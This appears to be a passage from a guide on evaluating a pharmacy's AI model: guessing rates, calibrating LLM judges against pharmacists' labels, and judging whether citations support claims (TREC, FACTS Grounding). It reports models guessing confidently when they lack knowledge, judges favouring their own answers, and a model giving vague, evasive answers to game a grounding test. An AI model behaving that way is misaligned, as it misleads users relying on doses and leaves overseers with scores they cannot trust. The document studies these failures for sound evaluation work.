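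### Guessing rates without documents

The most recent figures on guessing come from a test that supplies no documents. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, measures what models can recall about subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" estimates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The test also reports a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and so sets *t* at 0.5.

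The original paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), shows why both figures are useful. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, 39%, but Grok 4 gave a wrong answer rather than declining on 64% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 81% for GPT-5. Their net scores were therefore about 0 and −10.

Guessing rates have since fallen in some models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. On the October version, which has fewer easy questions, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third lowest, at 8%, so a low guessing rate does not indicate wide knowledge.

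A high net score doesn't rule out frequent guessing either. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that about 12% of its replies were wrong and about 9% were partial or declined. So it guessed on more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. At *t* = 0.9, the same replies would score below zero.

These rates measure how well models recognise gaps in their own memory. The pharmacy's assistant has to recognise gaps in the passages it retrieved, which may be a different skill. The pharmacy could use the rates to choose models to try, but it would still need its own unanswerable questions.

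### Choosing the threshold

The derivation does not require *t* to be 0.75. A critic could fairly object that the penalty is a value judgement, and that a tester who prefers System B can make it win by choosing a high enough penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the setting, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating an elevator's capacity.

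But reporting only accuracy also involves a value judgement. It sets *t* at zero, which counts a wrong dose as no worse than no answer, and few pharmacists would agree with that.

The hospital's safety committee can choose the threshold by deciding how many correct answers it would give up to prevent one wrong answer. If it would give up nine, the penalty is 9 and *t* is 0.9. It might choose a lower threshold for questions about where to store a medicine than for questions about doses. It should decide before seeing the results. A single penalty treats 41 mg and 400 mg as equally wrong, so the separate safety gate remains necessary.

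The pharmacy should also publish the number of correct, wrong and declined replies, so that readers can apply their own penalties. Readers who disagree about the threshold may still choose the same system, because anyone who wants the assistant to be at least 33% sure before it answers should prefer System B.

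## How is an LLM judge checked against human labels?

The pharmacy wants an LLM judge to catch dangerous replies that code can't, such as "half as much again as the usual maximum". The judge would read each reply and answer the question "Would a nurse who follows this reply stay within the dosing limits in force?" Before relying on its verdicts, the testers compare them with pharmacists' labels on the same replies to measure how often the judge gives false passes and false fails.

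### The procedure

1. Write the rubric, the grading instructions that both the pharmacists and the judge will follow. Include a few borderline examples.
2. Have two qualified people label every reply independently. Neither sees the other's labels, the judge's verdicts or which version of the assistant wrote the reply.
3. Settle the disagreements by discussion, or let a third pharmacist decide. Keep the original labels, because they show how well people agree.
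4. Split the replies into a tuning set and a calibration set. All replies to the same question go into the same set, so that the two sets don't contain near-copies of each other.
5. Adjust the judge's prompt using only the tuning set.
6. Freeze the judge, which means fixing the model version, the prompt, the settings and the code that reads its verdicts.
7. Run the frozen judge on the calibration set and count its errors.
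8. Repeat the check when the judge, the assistant or the questions change.

If the testers reword the prompt after seeing the results of step 7, they have used the calibration set for tuning and need fresh labels for a fair measurement.

Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) followed part of this procedure in *Dr-CiK* while building a benchmark for forecasting from documents. They labelled a sample of outputs from each step of an automated pipeline, then refined the judges' prompts until the judges were at least as strict as people. That target suits a pipeline that regenerates whatever a judge rejects, because a false fail only leads to another attempt. It would be a poor target for the pharmacy, because a judge that rejected everything would meet it.

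### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Suppose the calibration set contains 100 replies that the pharmacists labelled good and 50 that they labelled bad. A table of the judge's verdicts against these labels is called a confusion matrix:

| Pharmacists' label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95 | 5 (false fails) | 100 |
| Bad | 5 (false passes) | 45 | 50 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 95/100 = 0.95. **Specificity** is the share of bad answers that it fails, 45/50 = 0.90. **Youden's J** is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.85. It is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. (Some papers call the bad answers "positive", which swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves J the same.)

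J also shows how much of a real difference between two systems the judge will pick up. If a share *x* of a system's replies are good, the judge passes a share

sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

If one system's share of good replies is *d* higher than another's, its pass rate from the judge is J × *d* higher. A real improvement of 10 percentage points appears as 8.5 points when J is 0.85 but only 3 points when J is 0.3, and random variation could easily hide a 3-point difference.

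For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by J, or by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order. In one example, two judges grade 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a safety rule. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 acceptable responses. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B agrees with the labels more often (90% against 85%) but has a lower J (0.49 against 0.61). Acceptable responses outnumber violations eleven to one, so B's 64 fewer false alarms affect the agreement rate more than its 16 additional missed violations.

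J gives equal weight to the two error rates, which may not match a team's priorities. In another example from Collot and colleagues, one judge catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable responses, while the other catches 20% and wrongly flags none. The first judge has a slightly higher J, but a team that has to read every flagged response might prefer the second. The pharmacy worries more about false passes, so it could require a specificity of at least 0.9 and choose the judge with the highest J among those that reach it. Using J to compare systems also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every system's answers, which isn't true of a biased judge (a later section covers judge biases).

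### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose the pharmacists label 200 randomly chosen replies and find 180 good. A judge that passes every reply agrees with them 90% of the time, but its J is 0 because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with human labels from seven benchmarks. On one of them, HelpSteer2, a rule that gave every reply the same scores matched 60% of the labels, while three inexpensive LLM judges matched between 39% and 55%.

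**Cohen's kappa** corrects for agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example with 200 replies, the pharmacists pass 90% and the judge passes 100%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. For the judge in the confusion matrix, observed agreement is 140/150 = 0.933. The judge and the pharmacists each pass two thirds of the replies, so chance agreement is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.556, and kappa is 0.377/0.444 = 0.85.

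But kappa also depends on the share of bad replies. These figures are for a judge whose sensitivity stays at 0.95 and whose specificity stays at 0.90:

| Bad replies in the sample | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 93.3% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 |
| 2% | 94.9% | 0.40 |

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) quotes a popular scale for interpreting kappa. On that scale, this judge's agreement with human labels would be "almost perfect", "substantial" or "fair", depending on the sample.

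*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which are less distorted when nearly all labels fall in one class. But they can still give a bad judge a high score. PABAK is twice the agreement minus 1, so the judge that passes everything scores 0.80. Its AC1 is about 0.89, even though its specificity of 0 shows that it is useless.

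Kappa is better suited to comparing two pharmacists, because neither one's labels count as the truth. For an LLM judge, the pharmacy should report sensitivity and specificity against the settled labels.

### What counts as good agreement?

An LLM judge's agreement with people is usually compared with how well people agree with one another. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, two reviewers independently checked anonymised answers against 852 criteria. They agreed on 89.6% of them (kappa 0.75). A single LLM judgment agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time on average (kappa 0.74), so by this measure the judge was about as good as a second reviewer.

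Measured agreement between the judge and human labels must include the criteria on which people disagree. The majority verdict of nine LLM judgments agreed with one reviewer on 92.4% of all criteria and with the other on 89.7%, but it agreed with both on 95.8% of the criteria where the reviewers agreed with each other. If the pharmacy discards every reply on which its reviewers disagree, its judge will look more accurate than it is on the replies nurses receive.

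A judge can agree well with human labels overall but often disagree with them on one criterion, so a team that checks only the overall score might trust the judge where it is unreliable. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. The judges' majority vote had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the clinicians' consensus, but kappa for single criteria ranged from 0.34 ("Embellishes") to 0.97 ("No Referral").

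Agreement between judges is no substitute for human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed more with one another than with people on all seven benchmark samples that mainly used graded scales. On essays by language learners, a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), five judges graded summaries, medical answers and dialogue, using both the original rubrics and versions clarified without human labels. The clarified rubrics increased the judges' agreement with one another but not their agreement with people. A team that reworded its rubric until several judges agreed could therefore wrongly believe it had fixed the rubric.

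### Comparing rankings and scores

Sometimes the pharmacy only needs to know which version of the assistant is best. **Kendall's tau** measures how alike two rankings are:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose the pharmacists rank four versions A, B, C, D, and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau is a weak test with so few versions, since a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly.

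Tau measures only whether the judge and the humans rank the versions in the same order, so it is still 1 if the judge marks every version 20 points too low. Correlation doesn't detect this kind of error either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares 12 LLM judges with human scores on 977 Brazilian exam essays, marked on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school choosing by correlation could not have told that the harshest judge would fail far more students.

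The right measure depends on the type of label and on how the testers will use the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, notes that researchers commonly use kappa for categories and correlation for continuous scores. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports several measures together. Correlation compares the order of the grades, mean absolute error measures their distance from the human grades, and kappa measures agreement on the pass/fail decision. The pharmacy's release decision depends on a pass mark, so a high correlation alone wouldn't justify using the judge.

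### How many labels?

The standard error formula for a pass rate also works for specificity, with *n* as the number of bad answers. For a specificity of 0.9 measured on 50 bad answers, it gives √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.042, or a 95% margin of about 8 points. (The Wilson formula, which works better for small samples, gives a range from 0.79 to 0.96.)

| Bad answers labelled | Margin on a specificity of 0.9 |
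|---|---|
| 20 | 13 points |
| 50 | 8 points |
| 100 | 6 points |
| 200 | 4 points |

Labelling more good answers doesn't reduce this margin. If 10% of answers are bad, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 bad ones. If 1% are bad, the pharmacists would have to read about 5,000 answers to find 50 bad ones. The calibration set should therefore contain a much larger share of bad answers than normal use produces.

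The pharmacy can collect bad replies from older versions of the assistant, nurses' complaints, and cases that the code-based checks sent for review. It can also plant errors in good replies, although these may be easier to spot than natural errors. It should not rely on replies that the judge has failed. If every bad reply in the set came from that source, the judge would score a specificity of 1 by repeating its verdicts, because the set would contain none of the bad replies it misses. The set also needs a random sample of replies that the judge passed, and a record of how the testers selected each reply.

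Choosing between judges can take more labels than checking one. In simulations by Collot and colleagues, adding labels improved the choice up to about 1,000–2,000 labels and helped little after that. But the simulations used judges with error rates drawn at random from anywhere between 0 and 1. Real candidates usually have more similar error rates, so telling them apart may take more labels.

### Writing criteria for a judge

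*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) recommends that each rubric criterion test one thing, that no two criteria penalise the same error, and that together they cover everything a good answer needs. It also says the judge should be able to apply each criterion using only the rubric and the answer. The pharmacy's rubric therefore has to state that the adult limit is 40 mg a day, because the judge may not know it.

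Positive wording seems to help. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared rules for customer-support dialogues written in positive, negative and conditional forms, and with exceptions. Models from different providers agreed most on the positive form in all four comparisons. The largest difference was between a kappa of 0.83 for positive wording and 0.51 for negative wording. These figures measure agreement between judges, so they don't prove that positive wording brings judges closer to people. But "stays within the limit" is as easy to write as "does not exceed the limit", and the pharmacy can test both on its tuning set.

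Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each property. One reason is the halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer influences every score. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges score each quality of an essay in a separate call, a measure of this effect fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested judges on research agents, found that fine-grained judging detected errors more accurately than a single overall judgment. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same conclusions about their judges whether they gave them one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. Even with the whole rubric, however, the judges gave a verdict on each criterion, which the pharmacy needs to measure separate errors.

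### RAND's test of simple and complex judges

More elaborate judges can do worse than simple ones. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared five judge designs on four sets of expert-graded text. The simplest put the whole rubric into one prompt. Of the other four, one had a model rewrite the rubric, one had it grade a list of items one at a time, one had it split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and one used an automatic optimiser to tune the prompt.

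Dev and colleagues measured error as the average distance between the judge's scores and the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on a test of harmful responses, the error was 10% for the single rubric, 24% for the weighted sub-criteria, 44% for the rewritten rubric and 47% for the optimised prompt. They suspect that the optimiser fitted the prompt too closely to its synthetic examples. If so, the pharmacy should tune its judge on real replies.

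This result is compatible with the advice to give each property its own judge. In the sub-criteria design, a model wrote the sub-criteria and an algorithm set their weights, whereas the pharmacists would write each criterion and label answers against it themselves. The item-by-item design is closer to the pharmacy's plan, and its results were mixed. On 48 biology answers, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%, but GPT-4.1's error rose from 12% to 14%, which could easily be chance. The study covered five older models, four of them from OpenAI, and no reasoning models. Its safest lesson is to start with a plain rubric and add complexity only if it reduces errors on human-labelled answers.

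### Pass/fail or a scale?

Li, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026) that LLM judges agreed best with people overall on a 0–5 scale. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on three scales. Agreement was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10, where 1 means identical scores. The best scale varied by task, and 0–10 did best on open-ended chat answers.

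The study is sometimes relevant to choosing a scale, but not to choosing between a scale and pass/fail, because it didn't test pass/fail. Raters could also give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the result doesn't show that fewer categories are better.

*Autorubric* (2026) recommends pass/fail grading where there is a defensible threshold and a scale where the differences between levels are meaningful. In its test of one judge on criteria with ordered scales, the judge matched the human score exactly on 38–58% of items and came within one level on 85–93%. The pharmacy's safety judge should use pass/fail because the 40 mg limit is a clear threshold. A scale could suit the clarity of an explanation if the rubric describes each level.

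*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) argues for keeping a middle verdict. When it converted scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 to pass/fail, the new ranking of judges was almost unrelated to the old one. But the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, which rewarded judges that hedged. The result is a good argument against merging grades that way, but it provides little evidence about judges that choose between pass and fail from the start.

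Dropping a judge's "unknown" answers can also inflate its specificity. Suppose the judge grades 50 bad replies, fails 27, passes 3 and answers "unknown" for 20. Without the unknowns, specificity is 27/30, or 0.90, although the judge failed only 54% of the bad replies. Since the pharmacy sends unknowns to a pharmacist, it should report all three counts, and also how many good replies the judge sends for review.

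### The people who label

Labels from unqualified people can make an accurate judge appear inaccurate. In RAND's small pilot, three research assistants with at most introductory college biology gave scores that were further from the experts' scores than GPT-4.1's were (19% against 12%), although the difference was not statistically significant in the strictest analysis. If the testers had used the assistants' labels as the ground truth, they would have counted some of the judge's correct scores as errors.

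Experts also change their criteria as they read outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners build graders for a system that extracted well-known names from tweets. Some participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Several went back and changed earlier grades. One gave an output a bad grade solely to stay consistent with previous grades.

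The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. The pharmacy can still fix the criteria for one round of measurement. One participant suggested making everyone look at 20 examples first, which the pharmacists could do before finalising the rubric.

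If the labelling rule changes partway through, the human labellers have to relabel the earlier replies. Suppose they have labelled 100 of 300 replies when they decide that "take 40 mg now and 40 mg tonight" must fail because it exceeds the daily limit. If the first 100 keep their old labels, a judge that applies the new rule correctly will seem to make mistakes on them.

Tired reviewers also make errors, and Anthropic lists reviewer fatigue among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand. Short sessions help, and showing the replies in random order keeps these errors from falling mostly on one version of the assistant. The testers can also repeat 20 earlier replies in a later session. If a pharmacist labels several of them differently the second time, the cause may be fatigue or a changed criterion, and asking the pharmacist will usually show which.

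### When to repeat the check

Anthropic's suggestion that occasional human review is enough for a robust grading system holds only while the judge stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay judges, and the scores shifted in every pair. The largest change, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered scores by 133 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A school that made this switch between two years would have seen scores fall steeply even if its students wrote just as well. Keeping the old version isn't always possible, as another model became unavailable during the study.

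A small fixed sample can reveal such changes. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, but detecting the smallest, of 19 points, took about 100. Pass/fail verdicts carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so the pharmacy needs a larger sample. If a new judge reverses 5% of verdicts, a sample of 20 replies has a 36% chance of showing no change, and a sample of 100 has a 0.6% chance. Running the same judge several times makes its scores more stable but doesn't correct its systematic errors.

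What the pharmacy has to redo depends on what changed. A new judge can grade the saved replies, and the old human labels remain valid. A new version of the assistant may make mistakes that none of the saved replies contain, so the pharmacists need to label a sample of its replies. Replies to new questions need labels for the same reason. If a new guideline changes a limit, some old labels will be wrong.

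## How well can a judge tell whether a cited source supports a claim?

The pharmacy's code can confirm that a cited passage exists, that the search returned it, and that a quotation matches it word for word, but it can't decide whether the passage supports a sentence the assistant wrote in its own words. A reply with ten cited sentences requires ten of these decisions, too many for pharmacists to make on every test run, so testers usually have a model make them.

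### Labelling sentences and claims

The tester splits the answer into sentences, pairs each one with the passage it cites, and asks a judge to label the pair. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the three labels that TREC uses:

- Full support: the passage backs everything in the sentence.
- Partial support: the passage backs some of the sentence but not the rest.
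- No support: the passage backs none of it.

A sentence without a citation automatically gets "no support".

Suppose the assistant writes, "The adult maximum is 40 mg a day, or 20 mg in severe kidney disease," and cites version 7's dosing passage. If the kidney limit appears only in another passage, the right label is partial support, but that label doesn't show which half of the sentence is unsupported. Splitting the sentence into two claims shows this, because the judge then labels the 40 mg claim fully supported and the 20 mg claim unsupported.

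A claim can lose its meaning when a tester cuts it out of a sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* gives the example of a citation attached to the single word "tallest", where the claim to check is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Similarly, nobody can check "20 mg in severe kidney disease" without the name of the medicine and the words "a day". If a model adds the missing words, it can also change the claim, so someone should read a sample of its rewrites.

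TREC's labels also don't distinguish irrelevant passages from contradictory ones. For the claim "60 mg a day", a passage on storage and version 7's dosing passage would get the same label, even though the dosing passage shows that the claim is wrong. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a judge prompt with separate labels for contradictions and for sentences that need no source, such as greetings. The pharmacy should adopt both labels.

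### Entailment models, prompted judges and trained judges

Human annotators originally judged whether a source supported a claim, and the "According to P" test, introduced in a 2021 paper, was written for them. Researchers have since automated this work in three ways.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues scored citations with an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. Such models take little compute to run, but Jacovi and colleagues note that specialised classifiers can handle only short texts or can't do the reasoning that some answers require.

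A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions. RAGAS, an early toolkit that uses one, has a model break the answer into statements and check each against the retrieved text. Its faithfulness score is the share of statements that the text supports. RAGAS can find invented facts, but it can't find wrong citations because it checks each statement against all the retrieved text rather than the cited passage. For example, it would pass "40 mg" with a citation to the storage passage, as long as the dosing passage was also retrieved.

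A trained judge is a language model fine-tuned for the task, as in ARES, a 2024 framework. A small trained judge can be cheap enough to check every live reply, but it needs training examples and may do worse on documents unlike those in the examples.

The pharmacy can most easily start with a prompted judge, because the pharmacists can change its rules without retraining a model. Such a judge can work well on narrow questions. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to decide whether cited documents supported sentences in long reports. On 100 of these decisions, the model's average kappa with two human assessors was 0.68, compared with 0.71 between the assessors.

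### Weighted precision and weighted recall

To score a whole answer, TREC gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. **Weighted precision** averages the weights over the citations, and **weighted recall** averages them over the sentences:

weighted precision = (sum of weights) ÷ (number of citations graded)

weighted recall = (sum of weights) ÷ (number of sentences)

Here is a three-sentence answer from the pharmacy assistant:

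| Sentence | Citation | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The adult maximum is 40 mg a day, or 20 mg in severe kidney disease." | v7-dosing | partial | 0.5 |
| "Store the tablets below 25 °C." | v7-storage | full | 1 |
| "Take it with food." | none | none | 0 |

Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5.

Precision is easy to raise without improving the answer. If the assistant drops the citation from its first sentence, precision rises to 1, although the nurse now has less to check. Recall falls to 0.33, so testers need both measures. In 2024, one TREC run scored 0.70 on precision and 0.45 on recall, which implies that roughly a third of its sentences had no citation. An assistant can also raise recall by deleting its third sentence, even if the nurse needed its information about food.

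Both measures count every sentence equally. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* describes an answer about how long a character in a novel spent in a coma. The answer had five citations on words such as the novel's title, which was already in the question, and none on "three months", the requested fact. An average over those five citations could be perfect. The pharmacy should therefore report separately whether the sentence that gives the dose has full support.

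### GPT-4o and the human assessors at TREC 2024

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's assessors on 10,907 sentence-passage pairs from 45 submissions and 36 topics. GPT-4o saw one pair at a time and returned a label without an explanation. The assessors labelled the pairs from scratch on 22 topics. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it.

| | Assessors, from scratch | GPT-4o, same pairs | Assessors, shown GPT-4o's label | GPT-4o, same pairs |
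|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% | 44% | 49% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% | 26% | 32% |
| No support | 35% | 18% | 31% | 19% |
| Pairs | 6,742 | 6,742 | 4,165 | 4,165 |

GPT-4o's labels matched the assessors' on 56% of the pairs that assessors labelled from scratch, and on 72% of those where they had seen GPT-4o's label. Given how often each label occurred, chance alone would produce matches on about 34% and 35% of pairs, so kappa is roughly 0.33 and 0.57, respectively.

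Most of the disagreement was over unsupported sentences. When assessors working from scratch chose "no support", GPT-4o agreed only about 40% of the time. When it disagreed, it usually chose partial support, but it gave 17% of all the sentences marked "no support" full support. If the assessors were right, a pharmacy that relied on this judge would miss more than half of the citations that don't support its claims.

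The assessors were not always right, however. Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, and had an independent person label them from scratch. On topics where the assessors had also worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs, with the assessor on 31%, and with neither on the rest. The person's kappa on these topics was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors. On the other topics, it was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the assessors. These values are low partly because the sample excluded every pair on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed.

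If the independent person was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o labelled about 78% of the from-scratch pairs correctly (the 56% on which they agreed, plus 51% of the other 44%), and the assessors about 70%. Both assumptions are doubtful. Nobody rechecked the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed, and one person's labels aren't enough to establish the right answers. The independent person was also lenient, labelling half of the disputed pairs "full support". For these pairs, GPT-4o had most often chosen "partial support" and the assessors "no support", so a lenient reader would tend to side with GPT-4o even if the assessors were more accurate.

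The specific mistakes are better evidence that the human labels had real errors. Assessors sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one assessor chose "no support" for a claim that the singers Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages. Assessors also occasionally marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't back it, perhaps because they already knew the sentence was true. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as the same, missed unsupported details at the end of a sentence, and labeled passages as partial support when they only shared the sentence's theme.

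A second model can't settle such disputes. Llama 3.1 405B labelled the same 537 pairs, and on the from-scratch topics its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Thakur and colleagues interpret this partly as a sign that different models tend to give similar labels. If other models also share GPT-4o's tendency to choose partial support, a vote among them would repeat the error.

### Did GPT-4o's label influence the assessors?

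The rise in agreement from 56% to 72% may be due to anchoring, in which people stay close to an answer they have already seen. But seeing GPT-4o's label may also have made assessors reread the source and find a line they had missed, which would make their labels more accurate. The two conditions also used different topics, so the 14 topics may have been easier.

The share of pairs that GPT-4o rated as fully supported and the assessor rated as unsupported hardly changed (5.9% when assessors worked from scratch and 6.3% when they saw GPT-4o's label), so assessors still overruled GPT-4o when they thought it was badly wrong. But the share that GPT-4o rated as partially supported and the assessor rated as unsupported fell from 15.1% to about 8.5%. Anchoring that mainly affected borderline cases could produce this pattern, but so could better reading. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter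 would have to assign the same pairs at random to the two conditions.

The pharmacists can first label every pair without seeing the judge's labels, then reread the pairs on which they and the judge disagree. Only their first labels can be used to measure how often they and the judge agree independently.

GPT-4o did better at ranking systems than at labelling single sentences. Kendall's tau between its ranking of the 45 submissions and the assessors' was above 0.79 for both precision and recall, so the two rankings put about nine in ten pairs of submissions in the same order. Random errors on single sentences partly cancel out over hundreds of sentences. This helps a tester choose between two assistants, but it doesn't help when a nurse depends on a single citation.

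### TREC 2025 and the first-citation rule

In 2025 the organisers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model. Upadhyay and colleagues compared it with NIST's assessors on 17 questions and again found that the two produced similar rankings. They call the model a reliable substitute for manual grading at the level of whole runs.

GPT-OSS gave nearly every run a higher weighted precision than the assessors did, by an amount that varied from run to run. (A later section covers inflated support scores.) The assessors gave a run named gpt41 0.57 and one named hltcoe-gpt5.searcher 0.41. GPT-OSS gave them 0.63 and 0.68, which reverses their order despite the high overall correlation.

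In both years the assessors and the models graded only the first citation of each sentence. Systems in 2024 could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and Thakur and colleagues chose to label fewer of them per topic because reading them all would have left money for far fewer topics.

Under this rule, a sentence with one good citation followed by 19 irrelevant ones gets full marks, so weighted precision can't detect the excessive citation that it should penalise. A sentence that needs two passages to support it is rated as partially supported at best. A system that lists its passages in numerical order may score lower than one that puts the strongest first. When every sentence has a citation, precision and recall are identical, because both average the same labels.

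A pharmacy with a few hundred short replies can grade every citation. For each sentence, the pharmacy should ask the judge whether the cited passages together support the sentence, to find missing evidence, and then whether each passage contributes anything, to find unnecessary citations. Thakur and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o did better with one passage at a time than with several, so the pharmacists should check the judge's answers to the first question especially carefully.

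### FACTS Grounding

For Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, Jacovi and colleagues gave models 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. The whole answer fails if any claim lacks support in the document. This is a strict standard for long answers. If an answer makes 20 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being supported, the answer has a 67% chance of passing.

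The first version used three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model's score is the average of the three pass rates. It used a panel because models rated their own answers about 3% higher on average than other models' answers. Averaging reduces this bias, but it can't remove an error that all the judges share.

Before choosing a prompt for each judge, Jacovi and colleagues tested seven on about 400 answers with human labels. The wording greatly affected the results. With one prompt, GPT-4o passed 98% of the ungrounded answers. With another, it passed only 18% of them but rejected 39% of the grounded ones. With the chosen prompt, it passed 32% of the ungrounded answers and rejected 17% of the grounded ones.

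They chose each prompt by macro-F1, which averages an accuracy measure calculated separately for grounded and ungrounded answers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, macro-F1 was slightly higher for a prompt that passed 45% of ungrounded answers than for one that passed 21%. Youden's J was clearly higher for the stricter prompt (0.57 against 0.44), which the pharmacy would also have wanted because it worries most about false passes.

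The second version appeared in December 2025, in Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. It kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised their prompt. Cheng and colleagues tested old and new judges on 320 answers with human labels, 68 of them ungrounded. The published precision and recall figures imply these rates of false passes:

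| Judge | Ungrounded answers passed, first test | Ungrounded answers passed, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 51% (35 of 68) |
| GPT-5 | – | 32% (22 of 68) |

The new judges were better at catching ungrounded answers. The older judges' results also show that a judge's error rate on one set of answers is a poor predictor of its error rate on another, though changes in the prompts may explain part of the difference.

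Calling every answer grounded would be right 79% of the time, more often than either of the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) and GPT-5 (72%). The most accurate judge in the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 81% by calling nearly every answer grounded. Cheng and colleagues were right not to choose by accuracy, but their judges are still weak. GPT-5 wrongly called 27% of the grounded answers ungrounded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17%.

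These errors shrink the differences between systems on the leaderboard. The average J of the two judges is about 0.36, so if their error rates were the same for every system, a true difference of 10 points would appear as less than 4. A system whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%. The highest grounding score that Cheng and colleagues report is 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it may reflect the judges' errors as much as the model's grounding.

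A model could do well on a pure grounding test by giving vague answers. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that, but the reply doesn't answer the question. The judges in FACTS therefore also check whether each answer addresses the request, and they count evasive answers as failures. In the first version, all three judges had to agree before disqualifying an answer, so only the worst answers were disqualified. Disqualification lowered scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

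The judges in the TREC and FACTS studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The pharmacy still has to check its own judge, especially on unsupported sentences, which the tested judges most often got wrong.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

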